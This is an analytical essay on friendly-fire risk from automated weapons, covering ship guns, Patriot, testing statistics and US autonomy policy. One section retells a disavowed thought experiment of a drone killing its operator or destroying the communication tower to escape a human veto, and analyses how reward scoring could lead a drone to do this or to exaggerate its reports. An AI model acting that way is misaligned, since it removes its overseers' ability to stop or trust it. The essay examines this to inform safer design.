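On 4 June 1996, the Japanese destroyer Yugiri shot down an American A-6 attack aircraft during a gunnery exercise in the Pacific, about 2,400 kilometres west of Oahu. The A-6 was towing a target for Yugiri's Phalanx gun. The gun selected the aircraft instead of the target, either by locking on to it directly or by finding the target first and following the cable up to the aircraft. Both crew members ejected safely. Investigators concluded that Yugiri's gunnery officer had given the order to fire while the A-6 was still in the area the gun could engage.

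Those few seconds may have mattered because of the tests the gun applies to possible targets. The A-6 was presumably flying towards the ship at first, so it looked like a threat, and it was closer than the target behind it. Once it had passed the ship, the gun should have discarded it because it was moving away.

In another exercise accident, on 13 October 1989, the Phalanx gun on USS El Paso correctly identified and hit a target drone off the American East Coast. As the drone fell towards the sea, the gun still classified it as a threat and fired again. Rounds struck the bridge of USS Iwo Jima, killing an officer and injuring a petty officer.

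A weapon can harm its own crew even when it hits the right target. In 1983, USS Antrim's Phalanx destroyed a drone so close that debris bounced off the water and hit the ship, starting a fire and killing a civilian instructor on board. Heavier weapons can do far more damage to a nearby ship. In a 2020 exercise, an anti-ship missile from the Iranian frigate Jamaran hit the support ship Konarak and killed 19 sailors.

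Exercise accidents do not count as fratricide, but navies use the same gun with the same rules in war. Leaving it off can expose the ship to missiles. In 1987, two Iraqi missiles hit the frigate USS Stark and killed 37 sailors while its Phalanx gun was on standby. In January 2024, the destroyer USS Gravely used its Phalanx to shoot down a Houthi missile that came within a mile of the ship. A missile travelling at 300 metres per second would cover that distance in five or six seconds.

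### The gun at Lohatla

In October 2007, a 35 mm anti-aircraft gun malfunctioned during an exercise at Lohatla in South Africa and sprayed explosive shells around its firing position, where four other guns stood, killing nine soldiers. The gun was an Oerlikon GDF, a Swiss-designed weapon with two barrels that a computer can aim. Each barrel fires 550 rounds a minute, so together they fire about 18 shells a second. That would have left almost no time for the crew to stop the gun or for anyone beside it to take cover.

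Early press reports suggested that a software fault might have been responsible, but the South African military's inquiry reportedly blamed an undetected mechanical failure. If the inquiry was right, that failure made the gun swing and fire where it should not have, and neither the software nor a person selected those soldiers as targets.

This makes Lohatla weak evidence about machines that choose their own targets, although people still tell it as the story of a robot that turned on its crew. It is much better evidence of how deadly an automatic gun can be when it points the wrong way. Whether the cause was a broken part or a software fault also matters to other armies with the same gun. A broken part may affect only one gun, and inspectors can check the rest for it, although a poor design could make the same part break in others. A software fault would be present in every gun with that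 version, and all of them could fail under the same conditions.

### Colonel Hamilton's drone

In May 2023, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London about a drone that killed its operator in a simulation. According to IoT World Today's *AI Drone May ‘Kill’ Its Human Operator to Accomplish Mission*, the drone had to find surface-to-air missile sites and earned points for destroying them, but a human had the final say on each attack and sometimes refused. Verdict quotes Hamilton as saying that the drone "got its points by killing that threat", so it killed the operator who was stopping it.

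In Hamilton's story, the trainers then taught the drone that it would lose points for killing the operator. In the account quoted by Aviacionline, the drone instead began destroying the communication tower that the operator used to stop its attacks.

None of this happened, even in a simulation. Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* traces the correction to a notice the society posted on its website on 2 June. Hamilton admitted that he "mis-spoke" and said the story was a thought experiment from outside the military. The War Zone reported that he also said the Air Force had not tested any weaponised AI in this way, real or simulated. He still called the result "a plausible outcome".

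The events in the story are invented, but the reasoning behind it is sound. Suppose a training program awards a drone ten points for each missile site it destroys. There are 20 sites, and the operator refuses permission for five of them. A drone that obeys earns 150 points, but one that first removes the operator can attack all 20 sites and earn 200. Training favours whatever behaviour scores highest, so the drone could learn to remove the operator without any anger or wish for freedom.

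A penalty of 30 points for killing the operator would not change the drone's choice, because it would still score 20 points more by doing so. A penalty of 1,000 would make killing the operator a bad choice, but the drone could still raise its score to 200 by destroying the tower. The designers would have to think of every way to block the veto and penalise each one.

Awarding points only for attacks the operator has approved works better, because a drone that destroys the tower receives no approvals and earns nothing. But if the drone also reports what it sees, it can score more by making doubtful objects look like missile sites, because the operator will then approve more attacks. The designers would need to check its reports against what was actually there and deduct points for false ones.

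The outcome Hamilton called "plausible" is plausible only under certain conditions. The simulation has to include an operator or a tower that the drone can attack, and the drone has to try such an attack during training and continue to earn points afterwards. The danger arises in systems that have a wide choice of actions and learn long sequences of them from a score. Software that only draws boxes around vehicles in a camera image cannot learn this behavior.

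A simpler weapon can also attack more targets when its operator can no longer veto its attacks. This happens if the weapon is set to attack unless someone stops it and its radio link breaks. If the weapon needs permission to attack, losing the link allows no extra attacks, but an enemy can stop it by jamming.

### Broken parts, wrong targets and wrong objectives

Each kind of cause needs a different remedy:

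| Cause | Known cases | What could help | What would not help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical fault | Tang; probably Lohatla | An independent device that stops the weapon if it turns or points too far | Better recognition of friends |
| Wrong target | The chaff near Missouri; the A-6 over the Pacific | Better recognition, more distance, no-fire directions | More reliable steering |
| Wrong objective | None known in a fielded weapon | Scoring only approved attacks; a veto that the weapon cannot block | Better aim or recognition |

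Mechanical faults and wrong targets have both caused friendly fire in combat. The only example of a wrong objective is Hamilton's thought experiment, which doesn't show how likely one is. The other cases don't show which of their causes is more common, because nobody has published how many times crews fired these weapons safely.

The accident on Iwo Jima is hard to place in the table because it could be classed as either a wrong target or badly specified rules. El Paso's gun had correctly identified the object as a target, but it fired again because its rules still counted the falling wreck as a threat. Either way, the failure was much simpler than the one Hamilton described, since the gun's behavior was not learned and no human veto was preventing it from firing.

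Better recognition could make a wrong objective more dangerous. A drone that reliably recognises communication towers is better able to cut off its operator than one that confuses them with trees. If designers cannot be sure what a weapon has learned to pursue, they can still stop it with a separate device that its software does not control, such as a timer that disarms the warhead. The timer would also protect the crew from some mechanical faults, provided that it ran out before the weapon reached them, which on Tang would have meant within 20 seconds.

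## How large the loss could be, and what testing can show

The torpedo that sank Tang had one warhead, so the Navy could lose only one submarine to its fault. A drone with several missiles could hit several friendly units because of a single fault, and an army may have hundreds of identical drones in the air.

### What determines damage potential

A weapon's damage potential, the harm it could do before someone stops it, starts with the hazard of a single attack. A 2,000-pound bomb is more hazardous than a taser, and either is more hazardous with friendly troops nearby. The rest depends on how many attacks the weapon can make. Scharre lists the time until someone corrects it, its speed of attack, its ammunition and its reach. He does not combine them in a formula, but if each attack hits at most one friend, the limit is simple:

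most friends one weapon can hit = the smallest of (rate of attack × time until correction), ammunition, and friends within reach

Suppose a drone carries six missiles, attacks once every two minutes and has ten friendly vehicles within reach. If its operator stops it after four minutes, it can hit two vehicles. The number of missiles limits the loss only if nobody can stop the drone, in which case it can hit six.

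How long it takes to correct an error may depend on what the weapon does when its radio link fails. Scharre calls a drone "fail-safe" if it then attacks only targets that a person has already approved, and "fail-dangerous" if it may also shoot back in self-defence. A "fail-deadly" drone starts looking for new targets. Jamming a fail-deadly drone therefore extends the time until correction from perhaps a few minutes to the rest of the flight.

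Access to the hardware matters too. A ship's crew can cut the power to a gun that does not respond to commands, but the operator of a distant drone can stop it only through software. Whatever caused the wrong attack may also block the command to stop.

A faulty weapon can do harm without hitting anyone. If an armed drone stops obeying orders, friendly troops have to stay out of its area. Scharre compares the result to an accidental minefield.

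### One targeting fault in four weapons

To show how much autonomy changes the risk, Scharre compares four weapons that attack radars. He supposes that all four use the same seeker and have the same fault, which makes them mistake friendly or civilian objects for enemy radars. Two of the weapons, the HARM missile and the Harpy, exist, and the other two are hypothetical drones.

| Weapon | Who chooses the target | Time in the air | Friendly radars it could hit before a person decides again |
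|---|---|---|---|
| HARM, a homing missile | The person who launches it | About 4.5 minutes | 1 |
| Harpy, a loitering munition | The weapon | More than 2.5 hours | 1 |
| Semi-autonomous drone | A remote operator | Hours | 1 |
| Fully autonomous drone | The drone | 8 to 24 hours | One for each missile it carries |

The HARM and the Harpy can each destroy only one radar, but the Harpy is much more likely to find a friendly one. It flies more than 33 times as long and searches a wide area, whereas an operator launches a HARM at a known or suspected radar. The fault matters in a HARM only if a friendly object is in the seeker's view during the short time the seeker is active.

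The difference grows when many weapons are in use. Suppose an air force sends out 20 weapons of one type, each drone carries four missiles, and many friendly radars are within reach. Twenty Harpies could destroy 20 radars, because the operator can stop launching more but may not be able to recall those already in the air. Twenty fully autonomous drones could destroy 80. With 20 semi-autonomous drones, the loss depends on how many wrong targets the operators approve before someone notices the fault, which could be one or dozens.

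Scharre's case for the semi-autonomous drone therefore depends on how quickly its operators learn of a mistake. USS Gettysburg fired at a second friendly jet 92 seconds after the first, before anyone had corrected the crew. Operators of an anti-radar weapon could learn of a mistake even later. When a friendly radar goes off the air, they may think they have successfully attacked an enemy, and they may not find out otherwise until the unit that lost the radar reports the attack. An operator who approves a target every minute could approve many more before that report arrives.

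### Mass fratricide

Scharre warns of "mass fratricide", in which large numbers of weapons attack their own side. The likelihood of this depends on whether the weapons fail separately or together. Suppose an army launches 1,000 weapons, each with a 1-in-1,000 chance of hitting a friend. Their faults may be independent, or all 1,000 may share a single fault that makes every weapon hit a friend when it occurs.

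| | Independent faults | One shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of friends hit | 1 | 1 |
| Chance that no friend is hit | 37% | 99.9% |
| Chance of ten or more hits | About 1 in 10 million | 1 in 1,000 |
| Chance of 1,000 hits | Practically zero | 1 in 1,000 |

Measuring the error rate of a single weapon could not distinguish these two armies. Experience might not reveal the shared fault either. The army with that fault would have a 90 percent chance of completing 100 such operations without hitting a friend, and its commanders would then probably conclude that the weapon was extremely safe. The army with independent faults would hit about 100 friends over 100 operations, so its commanders would know they had a problem.

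Even a small risk of a shared fault can account for nearly all the risk of a disaster. Suppose 99 percent of each weapon's risk comes from independent faults and 1 percent from a fault they all share. The shared fault then has a 1-in-100,000 chance of occurring, about 100 times the chance that independent faults would cause ten or more hits.

One thousand hits is an extreme case, since every weapon would have to encounter both the condition that triggers the fault and a friendly target. There is no known case of mass fratricide by autonomous weapons. In 2003, Patriot's known classification errors led to only two shootdowns. Scharre argues that people prevented more because they could halt the system once they saw that it was not working properly. He considers it entirely possible that the conditions behind the loss of the Tornado would have recurred if enough aircraft had passed Patriot batteries,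 and that a system nobody could halt might then have shot down far more. This is plausible, given that Patriot batteries had repeatedly "fired" on friendly aircraft in training, but it is a counterfactual and does not show how many aircraft would have been lost.

Launching weapons in stages reduces the loss from a shared fault. If the army launches ten batches of 100 and checks the results of each before launching the next, it can stop after 100 hits instead of 1,000, and the expected loss falls from 1 to 0.1. If faults are independent, stopping after the first hit would mostly deprive the army of weapons that work. Staging requires someone to see what the weapons hit. That was not possible in the reported test near Chasiv Yar because the drones sent back no video.

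### Where shared faults come from

Copies of a weapon usually run the same software, so they share the same errors. Scharre cites estimates that rigorous testing can reduce errors to between 0.1 and 0.5 per 1,000 lines of code. The F-35 fighter has more than 20 million lines, so even the lowest rate would leave about 2,000 errors in every aircraft, though most would probably never matter.

A serious software flaw appeared when eight F-22 fighters crossed the international date line on their first deployment to the Pacific. According to Scharre, all their onboard computers shut down, and the Air Force nearly lost the aircraft. Everyone knew where the date line was, but testing had not shown how the software would react to crossing it. Testing more F-22s in the same place would not have revealed the flaw, because they would all have passed.

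Neural networks can share mistakes that people find hard to foresee. Scharre describes a 2015 study in which networks that usually recognised objects well also labelled patterns resembling static as animals or other objects, with more than 99.6 percent confidence. Every drone carrying a copy of such a network would make the same mistake about the same image, and raising the confidence threshold would not prevent it.

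An enemy may also cause a shared fault deliberately. Hackers could change the weapons' software, or the enemy could feed the sensors false data (spoofing). Scharre adds "behavioral hacking", in which the enemy learns how the weapons respond and uses that response against them. A random software error might appear when only a few weapons are flying, but an enemy who has found a weakness can wait until many of them are close to friendly troops. The 1-in-1,000 chance in the example is therefore a poor guide to the risk of such an attack.

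Removing the radio link would close one route for hackers, but Scharre thinks it would usually be a bad trade. He points out that malicious software can still get in during maintenance, and that without a link nobody can recall the weapons.

Scharre expects people to be safer in this respect because they vary, so thousands of soldiers are very unlikely to make exactly the same mistake at the same time. Training can make soldiers more alike, as it did when the Army taught Patriot crews to trust the system. Even then, after one battery had fired on White, another waited to examine the data on his companion.

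This protection weakens if many crews rely on one source. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) discusses Agent Network, which the Pentagon launched in June 2026. Its AI agents are meant to scan intelligence and operational systems continuously and present commanders with options. If a system like this misidentified a friendly unit and passed the error to twenty crews, each might have to notice it independently, with no other source to check.

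Weapons can also fail together even when each one works as designed. In May 2010, the Dow Jones share index lost nearly 10 percent within minutes, and automated trading programs at least made the fall worse by reacting to one another. American regulators later introduced automatic halts for sudden price falls. In war, as Scharre notes, nobody can impose such a halt on both sides. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2025) also treats interactions between systems in the same environment as a challenge, in addition to the peculiarities of each system. Testing weapons one at a time would miss such problems.

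### What error-free trials prove

Suppose a weapon completes n trials near friendly aircraft without attacking any of them. Its true error rate could be zero, but a weapon with a small error rate could also have been lucky. If the error rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of no errors is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−np)

The 95 percent upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5 percent. That happens when np is about 3, so

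upper bound on the error rate ≈ 3 / n

Statisticians call this the rule of three, and *Missing data as data* credits it to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. Medical researchers use it when no patient in a trial has suffered a particular side effect. The table applies it to the roughly 41,000 coalition sorties of the 2003 war:

| Error-free trials | Upper bound on the error rate | Friendly aircraft hit in 41,000 sorties at that rate |
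|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 in 100 | 1,230 |
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 123 |
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 12 |
| 123,000 | 1 in 41,000 | 1 |

A weapon that completes a thousand trials without an error could still shoot down 123 friendly aircraft in such a war. This number is an upper bound rather than a forecast, and the designers may have good reasons to expect far fewer errors. But to show from trials alone that the error rate is below 1 in 41,000, they need about 123,000 trials without an error, or about 195,000 in total if one error occurs.

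Each trial must also represent a whole sortie, during which several batteries may observe the aircraft many times. At 100 real flights a day, 123,000 trials would take more than three years, so testers would have to run most of them in simulators. CNAS's *Safe and Effective* (2025) recommends that the Pentagon give testers and contractors common, validated simulation tools. Validation matters because a simulator can reproduce only what its designers put into it. If they leave out interference between neighbouring radars, which Hawley blames for the false track that led to White's death, the simulated trials will not show how the weapon responds to it.

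The number of errors a test finds also depends on how carefully the testers look for them. For drug trials, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends checking how thorough the methods for detecting harm were before drawing conclusions from a count of zero. A weapons tester who records only launches will miss cases where the machine labelled a friendly aircraft hostile but the crew decided not to fire.

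People often claim much lower risks than their trials can support. Scharre recounts that when the physicist Richard Feynman investigated the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, he found that NASA's working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at around 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at around 1 in 100,000. To support the managers' figure from flights alone, NASA would have needed about 300,000 flights without a loss, or one a day for more than 800 years. It lost a second shuttle, Columbia, fewer than 100 missions after Challenger.

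### Why the bound weakens in war

The rule of three assumes that the trials are independent. Suppose testers record 1,230 flights and replay each one 100 times with small changes. They have run 123,000 trials, but if the changes never affect the result, they have only 1,230 independent ones. The upper bound is then 1 in 410 instead of 1 in 41,000. Richard and colleagues warn that correlated errors can make an estimate look more certain than it is, even if the estimate is still usable.

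Trials also have to resemble wartime conditions. Suppose a weapon never attacks friendly aircraft that answer its identification signal, but attacks one in 1,000 of those that are silent. If 1 percent of the friendly aircraft in the trials are silent, the weapon's overall error rate is 1 in 100,000, and testers have a 29 percent chance of completing 123,000 trials without an error. If jamming silences half of the friendly aircraft in a war, the same weapon's error rate rises to 1 in 2,000, and it would hit about 20 friendly aircraft over 41,000 sorties.

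IDA, an American defence research institute, makes the stronger claim that autonomous systems have so many combinations of inputs, memory contents, missions and possible actions that nobody could ever test even a representative sample. The conclusion is right in practice, but mainly because nobody knows how often each situation will arise in the next war, so testers can't draw situations from it at random. The number of combinations alone wouldn't prevent sampling, since a pollster can learn about millions of voters by questioning a thousand chosen at random.

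A software update weakens the evidence from earlier trials, because they tested a different version. Some of that evidence may still apply if engineers can show that the change does not affect target selection. Otherwise the count of trials restarts from zero, and a weapon updated every month would need about 4,100 trials a day to keep the bound below 1 in 41,000. Automation makes trials easier to repeat, and *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (2026) notes that Pentagon test policy emphasises automated data collection and reusable test scripts. But if developers keep correcting the software until it passes the same scripts, passing them becomes poor evidence of how it will handle other situations.

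Richard and colleagues reviewed 240 documented testing practices and asked whether they would work for agentic AI, meaning systems that pursue a goal through many steps, use tools and may remember earlier work. An agent that stores its experience may behave differently after a month even if its operators have changed nothing, whereas testers usually assume that their evidence stays valid until someone changes the system. Each of the agent's steps also affects the next, so a small early difference can lead to a very different outcome. The study covers command systems, not weapons, relies on public documents, and infers most of these difficulties without testing them. The difficulties would apply to a weapon that retained what it learned in combat, but much less to one with fixed software.

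The enemy is the hardest problem for this kind of calculation. Random trials measure how a weapon performs on average, but an enemy looks for the conditions in which it performs worst. Suppose a weapon always attacks friends in a situation that makes up one in a million of those it would normally meet. Testers would have an 88 percent chance of missing it in 123,000 random trials. An enemy who discovered the situation could create it every day. Jack Shanahan, the Pentagon's first AI chief, warned at the launch of the CNAS report that "the adversary always gets a vote", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics*. He worried that competition with China would push the Pentagon to field systems before testing them properly.

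### Testing for narrower claims

The Department of Defense's *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) includes adversarial testing, in which testers look for the worst cases by trying to make a system fail. This finds faults much more efficiently than random trials, but it gives no error rate, because nobody knows how often the enemy will find the same weaknesses, and testers who find none may have been less inventive than the enemy.

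The guidebook also lists runtime assurance, which generally means that a separate, simpler program monitors the main one during use and overrides it if it is about to break a rule. For example, the monitor could block any launch towards an area that friendly troops occupy. Engineers can test such a rule far more thoroughly than a neural network that recognises vehicles, but the monitor still needs the friendly troops' correct position. If both programs take that position from the same faulty map, both will fail.

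Richard and colleagues conclude that public evidence does not support broad claims about how agentic systems will behave, but that testers may be able to support narrower ones once their methods mature. The claim "This drone does not attack friendly vehicles" covers every place and every enemy. It would cover far fewer situations if it were limited to one model of drone over open ground in daylight, with a working link and known software. Commanders would then have to keep the drone within those limits, which may rule out the fighting where they most want to use it.

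They also propose defining when test evidence expires and making a named person or office responsible for the remaining uncertainty. For a weapon, this could mean that approval lapses when the enemy introduces a new jammer, and that someone is responsible for noticing the change. Some of the evidence would come from monitoring after deployment, but the errors detected this way may be attacks on friendly troops. Recording what the weapon would have chosen, without letting it fire, could provide some of the same information safely.

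CNAS recommends that contracts require developers to share information about a system's design, so that users and testers do not encounter "hidden AI". It also suggests adapting range safety rules, since the failure of an uncrewed vehicle puts no crew at risk. That would allow more ambitious trials, but the nine soldiers who died at Lohatla were standing near a gun during an exercise, so the rules would still have to protect everyone within the weapon's range.

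### Are such accidents inevitable?

If testing can't rule out rare failures, armed forces have to rely partly on handling them well. In *Normal Accidents*, the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that systems that are both complex and tightly coupled will have some accidents however hard an organisation tries to prevent them. Complexity means that parts can affect one another in ways nobody foresaw, and tight coupling means that a failure spreads so quickly that people have little time to understand it and intervene.

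Perrow's main example was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant, which Scharre retells. Moisture from a leaking seal got into an unrelated system and shut off two cooling pumps. The emergency pumps started, but someone had left a valve closed, and a repair tag covered the light that would have revealed it. Then a pressure-release valve stuck open, and its indicator light failed too. All of this took 13 seconds. Operators needed eight minutes to discover the closed valve and two hours and 20 minutes to discover the open one. Nobody had planned for this combination of simple faults.

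Scharre sees the same pattern in the Patriot shootdowns. White died after radar interference, a false track, an automatic setting and a misunderstood order combined within moments. On Perrow's view, the Army could have corrected each of those problems and still had a different accident later.

Research on high-reliability organisations is more optimistic. *Managing the Unexpected*, by Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe, studies organisations that run dangerous systems with few accidents. These organisations train their people well, stay alert to the possibility of failure and learn from near misses. On this view, the Army of 2003 is a poor test of what an organisation can achieve because, by Hawley's account, it had failed to act on earlier warnings and had cut its crews' training.

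The American submarine service is Scharre's best example of high reliability. Between 1915 and 1963 the Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat, an average of one every three years. After USS Thresher sank in 1963, the Navy introduced SUBSAFE, a programme that controls the design, materials, construction and testing of submarines. In 2003 an admiral told Congress that the Navy had never lost a submarine certified under the programme. The only submarine it had lost since Thresher was Scorpion, which was not certified.

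By the rule of three, forty years without a loss gives an upper bound of 3/40 a year, or one loss about every 13 years. Even that rate is much lower than one every three years, so chance alone is a poor explanation for the improvement. Other changes in submarines may have contributed, and a remaining risk of one loss in several decades would fit the record. Perrow's supporters can therefore accept everything the admiral said and still argue that SUBSAFE made accidents rarer without making them impossible.

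Supporters of Perrow's theory can also point to nuclear weapons, which armed forces have a very strong reason to handle carefully. In 1979 a training tape left in a computer made American officers believe for a time that a Soviet attack had begun. In 1980 a faulty chip caused another false alarm, with reports of 2,200 incoming missiles. Defenders of high reliability can reply that people caught both errors before anyone launched a weapon, as a reliable organisation should. They can also object that a prediction of an accident "eventually" can never be proved wrong. This is a fair criticism of Perrow's theory as a forecast, since the theory gives no date or rate, but it does not undermine his more useful claim that complexity and tight coupling make accidents harder to prevent.

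For autonomous weapons, Perrow's side seems to have the better argument. A submarine crew can respond to a leak, but nobody can respond during a fully autonomous weapon's attack, so the organisation has to do all its careful work before launch. Scharre also doubts that every armed force could match the standards of one small, specialised community. Soviet and Russian submarines had a far higher accident rate than American ones. High-reliability methods would still help with the work before launch, such as reporting a faulty IFF system to the next watch.

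Both approaches support slowing the system down where there is time. C-RAM, an American system that shoots down rockets and mortar rounds, automatically marks a sector around each friendly aircraft and will not fire into it. A person checks every target before the gun engages. Scharre compares that person to the automatic halts on a stock exchange, because the check keeps one wrong identification from leading directly to a series of attacks. A heavy attack may leave no time for this check. Perrow advises weighing the worst loss such systems could cause against the cost of an alternative, and giving some of them up.

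## How the risk shapes decisions to deploy

Commanders usually already have an automated weapon and must choose a setting, such as whether Patriot fires by itself or waits for its crew. They seldom have to decide whether to use the weapon at all. The best setting can change from one day to the next, because it depends on what is in the sky as well as on the weapon.

### When automatic fire is worth its cost

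For an air defence battery, the trade-off between losses to the enemy and losses to friendly fire favours automatic mode when

extra enemy missiles stopped × loss per missile > extra friendly aircraft hit × loss per aircraft

"Extra" means friendly fire in automatic mode that a crew approving each shot would not have caused.

In an invented example, one battery operates on two different days. It can fire automatically or only with crew approval, and in either mode it destroys 80 percent of the missiles it fires at. It shoots down one in 1,000 friendly flights within its reach in automatic mode, and one in 5,000 with crew approval. A missile that gets through kills two people on average, and so does hitting a friendly aircraft.

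| | Saturation attack | Crowded sky |
|---|---|---|
| Enemy missiles | 40 in five minutes | 2 in a day |
| Friendly flights within reach | 5 | 1,500 |
| Missiles engaged with crew approval | 15 | 1.9 on average |
| Missiles engaged in automatic mode | 40 | 2 |
| Missile deaths that automatic mode prevents | 40 | 0.16 |
| Friendly-fire deaths that automatic mode adds | 0.008 | 2.4 |

During the saturation attack, the crew has time to approve only 15 shots. Automatic mode engages 25 more missiles and destroys 20 of them, which saves 40 people. On the other day, the missiles arrive one at a time, and the crew nearly always has time to approve the shot. Automatic mode then kills 15 times as many people as it saves, although the weapon and its error rates are the same. With so few missiles, automatic mode would be worthwhile only if fewer than 100 friendly flights came within range.

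Suppose the sky is crowded and a commander doesn't know whether a saturation attack will come. Leaving the battery in automatic mode all day saves lives on average if the chance of an attack is above 5.6 percent, or about one day in 18. A crew that could switch to automatic mode as soon as it received a warning would get most of the benefit without endangering friendly pilots for the rest of the day. But the switch has to be safe. In 2003, an order meant only to prepare Patriot's launchers caused one of them to fire on Lieutenant White.

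Hawley criticizes Patriot but accepts that defending against an attack by many ballistic missiles clearly requires a high level of automation. He warns that operators who trust the system too little may not give it enough autonomy to cope with such an attack.

A wrong shot can also have consequences well beyond the aircraft it hits. Montgomery points out that an accidental launch by an American warship in the South China Sea could look to China like an attack, so the tolerance for error there is extremely low. This is a good reason to require permission for each shot in peacetime, even though the destroyer in her fictional scenario was lost because its crew had to give that permission.

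### Taking Patriot out of the fight

Patriot units in the 2003 invasion operated under Air Force control. After White's death, the Air Force allowed them to fire only when its controllers specifically authorised it, even in self-defence. A ballistic missile often arrives too quickly for that. Hawley writes that the decision in essence "took Patriot out of the fight". No Patriot fired again during the invasion, and luckily no more ballistic missiles came for it to stop. Similar restrictions were still in place when he wrote in 2017.

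The decision should be judged by what the Air Force could have expected, not by its luck. In the first two weeks of the war, Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles and killed three friendly airmen. At that rate, leaving Patriot free to fire for another two weeks would have saved lives if the nine missiles it engaged would otherwise have killed more than three people. In 1991 a single Iraqi Scud killed 28 American soldiers in a barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia.

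The restriction was defensible, although it looks like a mistake by that count. Coalition troops were closing in on Baghdad by early April, so the Air Force could reasonably expect fewer missiles. It had no explanation yet for the second shootdown and could not tell how soon another might follow. An F-16 pilot had already attacked a Patriot radar because he feared it was about to shoot at him. But the restriction left troops on the ground with less protection if more missiles came than expected.

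The crew that shot down the Tornado thought they were firing in self-defence at an anti-radiation missile, but the crews who fired on White thought they were engaging a ballistic missile. Withdrawing only the right to fire at anti-radiation missiles in self-defence would therefore have addressed only the first case. To prevent a repeat of both, the Air Force had to restrict Patriot's main function, which is shooting down ballistic missiles.

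The order made pilots safer from Patriot but left soldiers and airmen at the sites Patriot protected more exposed to missiles. The Air Force had authority over the batteries and flew many of the aircraft that Patriot endangered. An Army commander might have balanced the two risks differently, though this does not show that the Air Force weighed them unfairly.

### Armed robots that stayed behind sandbags

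The US Army was also cautious with SWORDS, a small tracked robot carrying a machine gun. It sent three to Iraq in 2007, but they reportedly never fired in combat. A soldier aimed and fired the gun by remote control, so SWORDS was not autonomous, but a fault could still have swung the gun towards friendly troops.

In 2008 the magazine Popular Mechanics reported that Kevin Fahey, the Army official responsible for ground systems, had said the robot's gun moved when it was not supposed to. Others retold this as a story in which robots had aimed at American soldiers in Iraq and the Army had withdrawn them as a result. The magazine later published a corrected account. The manufacturer, Foster-Miller, said there had been three uncommanded movements, all in tests before the robot passed its safety certification in 2006. It blamed a loose wire, a broken solder joint, and a motor that shut down on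 a slope, causing the robot to slide backwards. The three robots in Iraq had stayed there, and soldiers kept them in fixed positions.

This does not fully explain why the robots never fired. Caution may have kept them in place behind sandbags, where they may have had nothing to shoot at. Fahey also said that one really bad accident could delay the technology by ten or twenty years, a reason for caution that had little to do with the robot's reliability.

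### What the American directive requires

The US rules for deploying autonomous weapons are in Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued it in November 2012, and its latest update was in January 2023 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The directive is meant to make failures that could lead to unintended engagements less likely and less harmful. The 2012 version, quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, includes enemy jamming, false signals and decoys among the causes of failure, so a developer cannot dismiss a friendly-fire accident as the enemy's doing.

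Developers must verify the hardware and software and test the weapon under realistic conditions. If they later change the software, they must test again to check that the safety features still work. The controls have to show trained operators what the system is doing and give them clear ways to turn its functions on and off. The armed services must prepare training and doctrine, and commanders and operators must use the weapon with appropriate care and follow its safety rules (Garamone, 2023, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*).

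The directive requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve every target. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) distinguishes direct control, in which a person can override the machine, from control that people exercise earlier, through design and testing. It finds that the directive relies mainly on the second. It also quotes an American delegation to the UN talks, which argued that an operator who reflexively approves a weapon's recommendations exercises little judgment. Hawley made much the same criticism of how the Army had trained its Patriot crews.

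Some autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials, once before formal development and again before fielding. The officials include the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They check that the design limits failures, that testing has been adequate and that the weapon passes legal review. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need, but not the legal review.

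The waiver is consistent with the trade-off, because waiting to deploy a weapon leads to more deaths when an enemy is attacking. But an urgent need also tends to arise when testers have had the least time, so the officials would be estimating the risk of friendly fire from the weakest evidence.

Supervised weapons that defend bases and ships are exempt from senior review. This exemption may matter more than the waiver, because it covers the usual uses of Patriot, Aegis and Phalanx, the automated weapons that have hit friendly aircraft and ships. These weapons must still meet the rules on testing and training.

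Outsiders can't tell whether the Pentagon's review of autonomous weapons has stopped a dangerous weapon, discouraged developers from proposing one, or done neither. Before the policy was updated in 2023, Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official responsible for it, confirmed that no part of the department had ever triggered the full review process, according to FedScoop's *Pentagon’s autonomous weapon rules might be in for a revamp*. In September 2023, a spokesperson declined to discuss the review of any particular weapon, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023).

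Experience with an older rule gives some reason for scepticism. For about 20 years, Patriot and similar systems had to operate under "positive human control", a term nobody clearly defined. Hawley says the requirement had little effect on how the Army developed or used these systems, and that officials would declare it met if there was "a warm body" at the controls.

CNA argues that following rules does not guarantee safety. It cites a study in which self-driving cars were five times as likely to crash as ordinary cars, although they were never at fault because they followed the rules of the road. CNA therefore recommends judging autonomous weapons by how often they attack the wrong people or objects, and comparing that rate with the rate for weapons under human control. A directive can require good testing, but only this comparison would show whether friendly troops were safer.

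The January 2023 text of the directive is probably still in force in late 2026. The White House ordered an update on 5 June, but the deadline passed in September and no published replacement is known. The order also requires a review every year. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the directive has never had a fixed revision cycle before.

A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego warned in a letter to Hegseth that weaker safeguards or rushed reviews could lead to attacks on American and allied troops (Gallego, 2026). He added that an enemy might deliberately trigger such an accident with a hastily fielded weapon, hoping that the host country would then close its bases or airspace to American forces. He also asked how the new directive would prevent friendly fire caused by AI software that only recommends targets.

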